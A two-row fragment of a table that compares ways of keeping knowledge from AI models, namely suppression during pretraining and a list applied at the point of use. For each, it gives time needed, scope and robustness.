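| Suppression during pretraining | Months, and hard to reverse on purpose | A broad subject | Better than filtering alone, at the sizes tested |
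| List at the point of use | Hours | One vulnerability, if the request reveals the target | No |
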